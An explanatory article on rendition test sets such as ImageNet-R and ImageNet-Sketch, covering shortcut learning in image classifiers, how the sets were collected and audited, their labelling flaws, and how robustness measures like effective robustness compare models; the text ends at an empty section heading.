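# Rendition test sets for image classifiers and what they show about shortcuts

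## What is a rendition test set, and why might a classifier fail on it?

A rendition test set is a collection of pictures for testing image classifiers, the programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "lighthouse" or "strawberry". The classifier has already learned these classes from photographs, but the test pictures, called renditions, show objects from those classes in another medium or style, such as a pencil sketch, a painting, a cartoon, embroidery or a plush toy. The best-known sets are ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They test whether a classifier that does well on photographs has learned what the objects look like, or only what photographs of them tend to look like.

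A classifier that names photographs of lighthouses almost without error may well fail on a lighthouse stitched in wool, which a person would recognise at once. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of such renditions, and measured the effect on a ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images. The network got 7.9% of photographs and 63.9% of renditions wrong, with both drawn from the same 200 classes. It still named more than a third of the renditions correctly, whereas random guessing would get 0.5% right.

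### ImageNet and distribution shift

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs. The part relevant here was used for a yearly competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They chose 1,000 classes so that no class contains another (there is a class for German shepherds but none for mammals), collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to check them. Each image has exactly one correct label.

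For the 2012 edition of the data, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists 1.3 million images for training a model, 50,000 for validation, and 100,000 for testing, whose labels the organisers kept secret. Researchers therefore often use the validation images as their test set, as that paper did for most of its experiments. A classifier gives every class a score, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which the highest-scoring class is correct. Top-1 error is the share on which that class is wrong, and the ResNet-50 figures above are top-1 errors. The competition mainly used top-5 error, a more lenient measure that counts a miss only when the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

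ImageNet's test photographs come from the same sort of source as its training photographs, so they are in-distribution. A rendition set introduces a distribution shift, meaning that the model is tested on a different kind of image than it learned from. The distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the relation between an image x and its correct label y, p(y|x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

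*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-Sketch, points out that adapting to a shift is impossible in general unless something restricts how the training and test distributions relate. Renditions are a fairly extreme shift. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect photographs and leave out paintings and drawings, so a model trained on ImageNet has seen almost no embroidery. Its training data don't determine how to label an embroidered lighthouse, so the model has to extrapolate, and the result depends on which rule it happened to learn.

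### Shortcuts and overfitting

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a classifier could learn by which images they work on. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training images. Some work on the training images but fail on new images of the same kind, which is overfitting, and an ordinary held-out test set exposes it. A shortcut works on both sets of images and fails only when conditions change, while the intended solution keeps working after the change.

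Their toy example shows the difference. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to chance. It had learned where the shapes were, and testing it on more images with the old arrangement would not have revealed this.

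At least two other rules fitted the same training data. One uses the shape's outline, and the other counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the data favours the outline rule, though people prefer it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Whether a rule is called a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the classifier's designers wanted.

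### Shape, background and texture

Photographs of real objects contain many more cues. Wang and colleagues give the example of telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. A person might check whether the shell is domed or flat, and whether the feet are short and bent or webbed like fins. These are shape cues, meaning the outline of the object and the arrangement of its parts. But people mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier could do well by relying mostly on the surroundings, which are a background cue. Such a classifier would go wrong on a photograph of a tortoise in water.

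Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise cows on a beach, and another that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

Texture, the surface pattern of an object, is a less obvious case. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which people recognize as a cat but standard networks classify as an elephant. Unlike the grass around a cow, wrinkled grey skin is part of what an elephant looks like, so a sensible classifier would make some use of it. The problem is a rule that treats texture as the whole definition of the object and ignores its shape.

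### The argument behind the test

The case for testing classifiers on renditions has three premises:

1. A rendition keeps the class. A stitched lighthouse still counts as a lighthouse.
2. It removes or alters cues that happened to go with the class in photographs.
3. A classifier that relied on those cues therefore loses accuracy.

The first is fairly safe for broad classes but weaker for fine distinctions. Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 classes, partly because annotators would have struggled to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier.

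Renditions do change the cues found in photographs, but a set of renditions does not isolate any single cue. A pencil sketch usually removes colour, texture and scenery. A painting of a turtle may keep the sea, the sky and most of the colours, while a plush turtle has a fabric surface and may sit on a sofa. Many renditions also change the shape, since cartoonists enlarge heads and toymakers shorten legs.

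The third premise, that a model relying on shortcuts will lose accuracy on renditions, is the contested one, largely because researchers use it in reverse. They observe a fall in accuracy and want to conclude that the model relied on shortcuts. A model that relied on texture would lose accuracy on sketches, but so would a model that relied on shape if the artist distorted the shape, or if its method of detecting outlines worked only on edges in photographs. The premise itself can also fail, because a model might rely on texture when it is available and still manage well enough with shape when it is not. Geirhos and colleagues state more carefully that a model generalises only if the features it selected are still present after the shift. A fall in accuracy is a sign that something the model needed is missing or has changed, but it doesn't show what.

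Hendrycks and colleagues interpret their ImageNet-R result as support for the view that networks depend too much on texture. Renditions have unfamiliar textures, and training on images with distorted textures recovered some of the lost accuracy. They add that the same methods helped little with other shifts, such as photographs from a different country, so texture alone cannot explain robustness.

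*From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard the inference is. The researchers tested VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, on photographs, line drawings and looser sketches of the same 42 kinds of object. It labelled 79% of the photographs correctly, 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches. The photographed objects had been cut out of their backgrounds, so missing scenery cannot explain the drop. The researchers then froze the network's earlier layers and retrained only the later ones on about 51,000 drawings. After retraining, the network did as well on the line drawings as on the photographs, but it still did poorly on the sketches.

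The earlier layers, trained only on photographs, evidently already carried most of what the network needed to recognise a line drawing, and the problem was how the later layers used it. Singer and colleagues attribute part of that problem to texture bias. One could describe the later layers as having learned a shortcut or as simply lacking training on drawings, and the 14% is compatible with both descriptions.

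### Why human vision is the yardstick

People decide the right label for a picture such as a stitched lighthouse, and experiments suggest that they need very little of what a photograph contains to recognise an object. The psychologist Irving Biederman and his colleague Ginny Ju published the classic experiments in full in 1988, after Biederman (1987) had summarised them. They showed viewers common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds, either as professional colour photographs or as simple line drawings of the main parts. In three experiments the viewers named the object, and in a fourth they judged whether it matched a given name. Responses to the photographs were 11 milliseconds faster on average but had a 3.9% higher error rate, so overall performance was about equal. Colour gave no special advantage even for objects with a typical colour, such as bananas. Biederman concluded that edges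 are enough for initial recognition, but cautioned that this probably holds only where the edges have high contrast.

Later work qualified this result. In a 1991 study, *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification*, people named objects faster in monochrome photographs than in line drawings, and fastest in colour photographs, although the differences were not significant when they only had to verify a name. Tanaka, Weiskopf and Williams (2001) reviewed the evidence on colour and concluded that it helps people recognise objects that have a characteristic colour, but that shape matters more. People still recognise a blue rabbit as a rabbit, for example. So people use surface cues too, but losing those cues harms their recognition much less than it harms a classifier's.

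Practice does not fully explain why people recognise drawings better than an ImageNet classifier does, although adults have seen thousands of drawings and the classifier has seen hardly any. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* cites findings that people can recognise line drawings without any previous experience of them, and that infants can do so a few months after birth. According to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, people can see a house in a square with a triangle from a very early age. This evidence concerns drawings and may not apply to origami or tattoos.

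If people can name the object in a picture, the picture still contains enough information to identify it, so a classifier that fails has not been given an impossible task. But human-level accuracy does not show that a classifier recognises objects the way people do. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart. The ability vanished when the experimenters controlled for smell, because the rats had been relying on the odour of the paint.

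Human accuracy can't be taken for granted either. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, measured it for 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image, including pictures from ImageNet-Sketch. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and viewers chose among 16 broad categories such as chair or dog. This is far easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include dozens of dog breeds. The best models matched or beat these viewers on most of the 17 sets, but people remained more robust on five, including sketches.

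The same researchers also compared which images people and models got wrong, after correcting for chance agreement. On sketches, most models made similar mistakes, even when their designs were quite different, while people made different ones. A few models trained on hundreds of millions of images made mistakes more like people's. One of them was CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions.

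### Noise, blur and unknown classes

Rendition sets are easy to confuse with corruption sets, which add noise, blur and similar damage to photographs. The standard corruption set is ImageNet-C, which uses software to apply 15 corruptions, at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's own validation images. A researcher can compare a blurred photograph of a lighthouse with the clean original, which shows the same lighthouse in the same setting. An embroidered lighthouse has no such original, and the person who made it by hand chose which details to keep. Progress on one kind of test need not carry over to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on about ten times more labelled images helped greatly on ImageNet-C but hardly at all on ImageNet-R, a rendition set, although some other methods helped on both.

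Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for tests in which the picture shows a class the model has never learned and the model should flag it as unknown. This shared term causes a good deal of confusion. In a rendition test, the correct answer is always one of the classes the model has learned. A model that flagged a stitched lighthouse as unlike anything in its training data would be right, but it would get credit only if it labeled it "lighthouse".

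## How were ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and similar sets built?

Researchers built both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch by searching the web for pictures and cleaning the results by hand. The two sets differ in which classes they cover, which styles they include and how strictly researchers checked the images, and these differences affect the scores. Both sets still contain some images that look more like photographs than renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch has some duplicate drawings.

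### ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R from 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, an average of 150 per class. They left out the other 800 classes for several reasons. Some classes, such as terrier breeds, look alike, and the team wanted any wrong answer to be an obvious mistake. Some objects rarely appear in art, and the team found renditions of strawberries much easier to collect than renditions of radiators. A few classes, such as triceratops, already had many renditions in ImageNet, so they would have been a poor test of unfamiliar images.

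The final list only partly achieves that last aim. More than half of the classes are animals, and 31 are dog breeds. The list includes both the Italian greyhound and the whippet, and both the toy poodle and the standard poodle. The breeds in each pair differ mainly in size, which a cartoon of a dog seldom shows.

To find images, the team searched mainly on Flickr for class names combined with style words, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Other style words included graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculpture, tattoo, plush object and video game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then picked out the results that showed the named object. Finally, graduate students checked by hand that each remaining image had the correct label and did not also show an object from another class.

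ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out renditions, and they mostly did. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions. It labeled 1.18% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, about 15,000, as renditions.

ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, which came out a year earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues left out mirror-image duplicates, completely black images, and the drawings for "pirate ship", a class they considered incorrectly collected. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 images per class, so at most about 10,000 images across ImageNet-R's 200 classes, or a third of the set, can come from it. Because the two sets overlap, a model's results on them are not independent.

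### The supposed ResNet-50 filter

The ImageNet-R entry in TensorFlow's online dataset catalogue describes an additional step, in which the collectors kept only images that ResNet-50 models misclassify. If they did, ResNet-50's low score would result from the selection, and any comparison with another network would be unfair to ResNet-50.

The entry is almost certainly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such filter, and neither does their co-author Basart (2021), whose dissertation, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, also describes the collection steps. The scores are also evidence against such a filter. ResNet-50 labels 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly, but only 2.2% of ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs that some of the same researchers did filter in this way.

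Someone probably copied the phrase about ResNet-50 into TensorFlow's ImageNet-R entry by mistake. The same phrase appears in the ImageNet-A entry, where it is correct. In the ImageNet-R entry, it follows a full stop but starts with a lowercase letter, as if pasted in.

### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang and colleagues wanted a set of sketches that matched ImageNet's validation set in classes and size. The sketch collections they knew of had 7, 125 and 345 classes. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and accepted only black-and-white results. They took 100 images per class, then deleted by hand any that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class.

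The team behind ImageNet-Sketch aimed for 50 images per class. Where fewer than 50 remained after cleaning, they added flipped and rotated copies. A classifier that recognises a drawing will probably recognise its mirror image too, so the copies add little information. They also give extra weight to the remaining drawings in classes where good sketches were scarce.

The paper and the project's GitHub page, *ImageNet Sketch*, both give the size of the set as 50,000 images, but the paper's own results imply a larger number. Wang and colleagues compared AlexNet, an older image network, with a version they had trained further by their own method. Both networks got the same 5,025 images right, and AlexNet got another 1,098 right, for a total of 6,123. They report AlexNet's accuracy as 12.04%, which implies a set of about 50,860 images. The other network's figures give almost the same size.

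TensorFlow's catalogue lists 50,889 images in the released version of ImageNet-Sketch, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the same number, so some classes must have more than 50 images. The extra images make up less than 2% of the set and hardly affect scores, but a researcher who divides the number of correct predictions by 50,000 will get a slightly inflated accuracy.

Covering all 1,000 classes has a greater effect. ImageNet-Sketch includes the fine distinctions that Hendrycks and colleagues avoided, as well as classes that a black-and-white drawing can't fully convey, such as "red wine". AlexNet labelled one picture from this class "goblet", and Wang and colleagues concede that part of a goblet is visible in it. Some errors on ImageNet-Sketch are therefore not failures to recognise sketches. The graduate students who checked ImageNet-R were supposed to remove pictures with more than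 one valid label.

### PACS, DomainNet and Stylized-ImageNet

PACS is much smaller, with seven classes and about 10,000 images in the four styles that give the set its name: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Researchers usually train a model on three of the styles and test it on the fourth, so a model tested on the sketches has already learned the same classes from paintings and cartoons as well as photos. This measures whether training on several styles helps a model with a new one, whereas ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were meant for models trained only on photographs.

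DomainNet applies the same idea on a larger scale, with 345 classes and about 596,000 images in six parts. Researchers use it for training as well as testing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count 175,327 photographic images, 172,500 quick doodles, 75,759 paintings, 70,386 sketches, 53,201 infographics and 48,833 pieces of clip art. Many of the classes, such as "The Great Wall of China", aren't in ImageNet, so researchers have to test ImageNet classifiers on a subset with compatible classes, called ImageNet-D.

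Stylized-ImageNet uses a style-transfer network, rather than human artists, to give ImageNet's photographs the colours and brushwork of paintings. The network repaints one image in the style of another, mostly keeping the outlines and layout but replacing the original textures. Because the process is automatic, it can produce a training set as large as ImageNet, and researchers have used the dataset mainly for training. The algorithm changes only the surface of the image, whereas a cartoonist might also give a dog a bigger head or leave out the grass.

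| Set | Classes | Styles | Images | Matching photograph for each image? | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 200 of ImageNet's | Many, from paintings to plush toys | 30,000 | No | Testing |
| ImageNet-Sketch | All 1,000 of ImageNet's | Black-and-white sketches | 50,889 | No | Testing |
| PACS | 7 | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | About 10,000 | No | Training and testing |
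| DomainNet | 345 | Photo, painting, clip art, sketch, infographic, doodle | About 596,000 | No | Training and testing |
| Stylized-ImageNet | All 1,000 of ImageNet's | Photographs repainted by an algorithm | About as many as ImageNet | Yes | Mainly training |

### How the design affects the score

ImageNet-R uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and these are easier than ImageNet's classes as a whole. ResNet-50's error on photographs is 7.9% for the 200 classes and 23.9% for all 1,000. Its error on ImageNet-R's renditions is 63.9%, which is 56 percentage points higher than its error on photographs of the same classes. Using the error for all 1,000 classes as the baseline would understate this gap as 40 points. Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch aren't directly comparable either, because ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes.

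The selection also favours objects that people like to draw, sew and sculpt. These objects often have a conventional image, like the red-and-white striped lighthouse, which may make renditions of them easier to recognise than a drawing of a radiator. An ImageNet-R score covers only these popular subjects, so it doesn't show how a model would handle the 800 classes left out.

Pooling the styles into one accuracy score can hide which styles a model handles badly. Suppose a third of a test set were line drawings. A model that labelled 20% of the drawings and 44% of the other images correctly would score 36% overall, and so would a model that labelled 40% of the drawings and 34% of the other images correctly.

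Results on PACS suggest that such differences between styles are real. When Wang and colleagues held out each style in turn, their AlexNet baseline labelled 87.7% of the photographs correctly, about 63% of the paintings and of the cartoons, and 54% of the sketches. ImageNet-R mixes flat drawings with photographs of toys and sculptures, which have depth, natural lighting and often a real room behind them. A model's overall score on it therefore depends on how many pictures of each kind Flickr happened to supply.

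The lack of matching photographs is harder to correct for. With ImageNet-R, researchers can only compare average accuracy on renditions with average accuracy on photographs of different objects, in different poses and settings, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with style.

ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs whose collectors tried to repeat ImageNet's original procedure, gives some idea of the size of that part. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, classifiers lost 11 to 14 points on it, although the style had not changed. A later analysis attributed most of the loss to a statistical bias in how the collectors had chosen the photographs, and put the remainder at 3.6 points. Even 14 points is far below ImageNet-R's gap of 56 points, so the change to renditions must account for most of that gap. But a difference of a few points between two rendition sets could easily come from how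 the images were collected.

### Images of the wrong kind

Mayilvahanan and colleagues audited twelve test sets, six related to ImageNet and six from DomainNet. They took 1,000 images from each and sorted them by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. The ImageNet-R sample contained 22 natural images, 859 renditions and 119 ambiguous cases.

To sort whole datasets, they then trained two classifiers on 13,000 hand-labelled images from LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. One detected natural images and the other detected renditions. An image counted as ambiguous if the two disagreed. This method classified the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R as 9.75% natural, 64.42% rendition and 25.83% ambiguous.

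| Set | Natural, by hand | Rendition, by hand | Ambiguous, by hand | Natural, by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 2.2% | 85.9% | 11.9% | 9.75% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9% | 93.7% | 1.4% | 3.69% |
| DomainNet, paintings | 10.1% | 79.5% | 10.4% | 13.97% |
| DomainNet, clip art | 4.8% | 93.3% | 1.9% | 8.28% |
| DomainNet, sketches | 2.4% | 94.2% | 3.4% | 3.10% |
| DomainNet, infographics | 13.4% | 72.0% | 14.6% | 11.17% |
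| DomainNet, doodles | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.35% |
| DomainNet, photographs | 83.6% | 11.1% | 5.3% | 80.07% |
| ImageNet validation | 93.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 89.10% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues list ImageNet-R among the sets with considerable contamination, which they define as at least 5% of images coming from the opposite domain. That classification depends on the software's estimate of 9.75%. By hand they found 2.2%, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance in a 1,000-image sample.

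The software probably overestimates the number of natural images. It labeled 1.35% of DomainNet's doodles, more than 2,000 images, as natural, while the hand check found none in 1,000. When a set is almost entirely renditions, a classifier that mistakes even a small share of them for photographs will produce many false positives.

But the hand count of natural images in ImageNet-R may be somewhat low, though the true share is probably closer to 2% than to 10%. To speed up labelling, the researchers had a rough classifier suggest a label for each image before the annotator saw it. They had trained the classifier on several of the same test sets, with ImageNet-R images as examples of renditions, so it would have tended to suggest "rendition" for a stray photograph. One annotator then checked the images 25 at a time. The same person labelled the LAION images at a rate of 750 to 1,000 an hour.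 When two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of these, the majority vote matched the original label 93% of the time.

The result also depends on what counts as a rendition. The audit classified images mainly by texture, counting those with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back were ambiguous, and so were sculptures with real objects around them. The images the annotator labelled natural included a sculpture and a large wooden ant. Hendrycks and colleagues had searched for sculptures and tattoos on purpose, so much of the ambiguous 12% may be images they meant to include. The same rule may explain some of the images labelled natural in ImageNet-Sketch, since a carefully shaded pencil drawing can have very realistic texture.

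Stray photographs could inflate ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by about one to six points, assuming it does as well on them as on ImageNet's own photographs and gets about 92% right. If they make up 2.2% of ImageNet-R, the network's accuracy on the remaining images is about 35%, slightly below the reported 36.1%. If they make up 9.75%, it is about 30%. Either way, the network does far worse on renditions than on photographs. A six-point inflation would matter more when researchers compare training methods, because many methods' scores differ by less than that.

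Mayilvahanan and colleagues also released cleaned versions of the test sets. They raised the software's thresholds until 98% of the images it accepted from a LAION validation sample were of the right kind. ImageNet-R kept 15,847 of its 30,000 images and all 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch shrank to 34,564 images and lost nine classes.

The cleaning removed almost half of ImageNet-R, but roughly 10,000 of the removed images were good renditions, because the strict setting keeps only about 60% of the images that the annotator had labelled as renditions. The remaining images are the most obvious renditions, probably with a larger share of flat graphics and a smaller share of toys than the original set. A model trained only on natural images scored on average about four points lower on the cleaned rendition sets than on the originals, but some of that drop may come from the change in styles.

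### Wrong labels

A proper rendition can also have the wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images from ImageNet and several related test sets that models tend to get wrong. An annotator checked a sample of the images from the related test sets and could reach a decision on 143. The label was wrong for 41% of these, and for 34% of the sketches among them.

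ImageNet-Sketch as a whole surely has a much lower rate of wrong labels. If a drawing of a whippet is labelled "beagle", a model that correctly answers "whippet" is marked wrong, so a collection of a model's failures will include mislabelled images as well as hard ones. The finding still matters for interpreting high scores. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes but the bad labels remain, so bad labels account for a growing share of the errors.

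Some faults come from ImageNet itself. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that annotation errors in ImageNet carry over directly into test sets derived from it. Stylized-ImageNet is especially vulnerable because each repainted photograph keeps the original's label. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist of newly collected pictures, so they don't contain the errors in individual ImageNet photographs. But their classes come from ImageNet, including any that overlap or have misleading names, and a bad search term can spoil all the images for a class.

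## How are classifiers compared on a rendition test set?

Classifiers that recognise photographs better usually recognise more renditions too, so researchers compare a classifier's accuracy on renditions with its accuracy on photographs of the same classes. They use three measures, called the accuracy gap, relative robustness and effective robustness, which can rank the same models differently.

### Scoring a 1,000-class model on 200 classes

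A standard ImageNet classifier scores all 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-R covers only 200 of them. The usual practice is to ignore the other 800 scores and count the highest of the remaining 200 as the model's answer. Suppose a model shown a cartoon of a lighthouse gives its highest score to "comic book", which is not one of the 200, and its second-highest to "lighthouse". Ignoring the 800 scores turns this error into a correct answer. The restriction can raise a model's accuracy but never lower it, so two published accuracies are comparable only if both were computed with it or both without it.

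The test on photographs also needs to be limited to the 200 classes, because they are easier to classify than the full 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet's photographs of these classes ImageNet-200.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, matched the classes in this way for every test set that covers only some of ImageNet's classes. They also redrew their main plots using ImageNet accuracy on all 1,000 classes, and their conclusions still held. A mismatch in classes mainly distorts the size of an accuracy gap. ImageNet-Sketch needs no matching because it covers every class.

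### Three measures

The accuracy gap is accuracy on photographs minus accuracy on renditions. The gap can grow even when a model improves on both kinds of image, and a model that guessed at random would have no gap. Hendrycks and colleagues added self-attention, a component that helps a network relate distant parts of an image, to a ResNet-50. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on photographs and 0.7 points on renditions, so the gap grew from 56.0 to 56.2 points.

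Relative robustness is the change in accuracy on renditions that a modification brings. If f is the original model, f′ the modified one, and acc₂ the accuracy on renditions, then:

relative robustness = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

This comparison shows whether the modification helps with renditions, but a modification that improved the model on every kind of image would also score well.

Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to separate the two effects. It is accuracy on renditions minus the accuracy one would expect from the model's performance on photographs, acc₁:

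effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The function β supplies the expected accuracy. To find it, the researchers take baseline models, which are trained only on ImageNet's standard training set and without any special measures for robustness. They convert each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), and fit a straight line with slope w and intercept b:

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is more than three times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%. The researchers chose this scale because it gave the best fits. A model on the fitted line has an effective robustness of zero.

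Effective robustness can also be misleading, because a modification can raise it while lowering accuracy on both photographs and renditions. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful modification should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

### A worked example

Hendrycks and colleagues report the accuracies needed to compare two modified versions of ResNet-50. One was trained adversarially, on photographs with small pixel changes designed to cause errors. The other was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which add distorted copies of photographs to the training data. The line in this example passes through only two ordinary models, ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-152.

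| Model | Photographs | Renditions | Gap | Relative robustness | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 | Baseline | 0 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 | Not a modification | 0 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 | −4.7 | about +23 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 | +10.7 | about +11 |

ResNet-50's accuracy has a logit of 2.456 on photographs and −0.571 on renditions, and ResNet-152's has logits of 2.618 and −0.352. The line through these two points has a slope of about 1.356 and an intercept of about −3.902. The adversarially trained model's accuracy on photographs is 74.9%, a logit of 1.093, so the line gives a logit of 1.356 × 1.093 − 3.902 = −2.42 for renditions, or 8.2%. The model's actual accuracy on renditions was 31.4%, about 23 points higher.

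The adversarially trained model has the smallest gap and the highest effective robustness, but it labels the fewest renditions correctly. The unmodified ResNet-50 would be a better choice for classifying drawings.

The adversarially trained model's effective robustness also depends on a long extrapolation. The two baseline models are only 1.1 points apart on photographs, and this model is 17 points below them. Its effective robustness would be about +30 if ResNet-152 had scored half a point lower on photographs, and about +17 if it had scored half a point higher. The figure for DeepAugment and AugMix would stay between 11.0 and 11.5, because that model's accuracy on photographs is almost the same as ResNet-50's.

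The line that Taori and colleagues fitted is much more reliable because their standard models extend down to AlexNet, which gets 56.5% on ImageNet. They found an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, close to the result from the two-model line. For a different adversarially trained network, with added layers for removing noise, they found an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always lower accuracy on renditions, and effective robustness alone would not have shown this difference between the two adversarially trained networks. No single measure is enough, so a useful report gives the accuracy of both the original and modified models on ImageNet and on renditions.

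### How well do photographs predict renditions?

Effective robustness is meaningful only if accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on renditions. Taori and colleagues studied such relations with 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a modification meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on substantially more data.

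R² measures how well each line fits, as the share of the variation in accuracy between models that the line accounts for. It rounded to 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to replicate ImageNet's, and was 0.95 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. Results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch followed the same general trend.

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) tested a different collection of models in *LCA-on-the-Line*. Among 36 models trained on ImageNet's labels, R² was 0.80 for ImageNet-R and 0.82 for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.996 for ImageNetV2. For ImageNet-R they used accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but this class mismatch can't be the main reason for the looser fit, since ImageNet-Sketch has no mismatch and its fit is about as loose.

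Because the fit is looser, a model that scores lower on ImageNet can score higher on ImageNet-R. In the same study, a version of ResNet-50 scored 79.5% on ImageNet and 36.5% on ImageNet-R, while ViT-L, a large network with the newer transformer design, scored 76.8% and 42.2%.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models for the same pattern in other kinds of image. They found close linear relations for satellite images, wildlife photographs and several sets of small photographs. Neural networks and much older methods, such as labelling an image by its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on the same line. Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of training data moved it only along the line. Their main results don't include renditions, so they don't establish how well the pattern holds for drawings.

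It is not obvious why there should be a line at all. Older theory only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, and when the shift is large, that limit allows almost any combination. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model in which a line does appear:

1. Images are points in a space with d dimensions. Two classes form round clouds centred on opposite points, μ and −μ.
2. The distribution shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ. It also moves the centres in a random direction.
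3. A linear classifier's accuracy before the shift depends on how well its own direction lines up with μ.
4. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the classifier's direction, so the random movement hardly affects accuracy. Only α and γ matter.

The result is Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁), where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, a rescaling very similar to the logit. The possible deviation from this line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The argument requires the classifier to be independent of the random direction. If extra training data contain information about that direction, a model can be above the line.

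### When the line fails

The same researchers found cases where the accuracies did not fall along a clear line. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours, with test images from a hospital that is not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on new data. They retrained the last layer of Camelyon17 networks thousands of times, often with a method that pushes the copies to rely on different features. Past a certain point, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy on the new one. They found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of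 five other datasets.

They attribute this to cues that can point to one class in the training data and another in the test data. A model that relies more on such a cue does better on familiar images and worse on the others. They argue that earlier studies missed this because they compared models that were too similar, for example only models that had finished training.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant or shortcut features, can produce a negative correlation between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on a shifted one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that misleading correlations in the data can bend the usual straight-line relation between the two accuracies into a moon shape.

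Classifiers that are more accurate on photographs also tend to be more accurate on ImageNet-R. This is weak evidence against the idea that classifiers have improved on photographs mainly by relying more on cues that renditions lack. It is weak partly because developers mostly select published models for their accuracy on photographs, which is the kind of narrow selection that Teney and colleagues warn about. Renditions also tend to remove texture and scenery rather than replace them with those of another class. A model that relied more on those cues might therefore gain nothing on renditions but lose little, and the line relating the two accuracies would then be flatter but would not slope downwards.

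### The line depends on the training data

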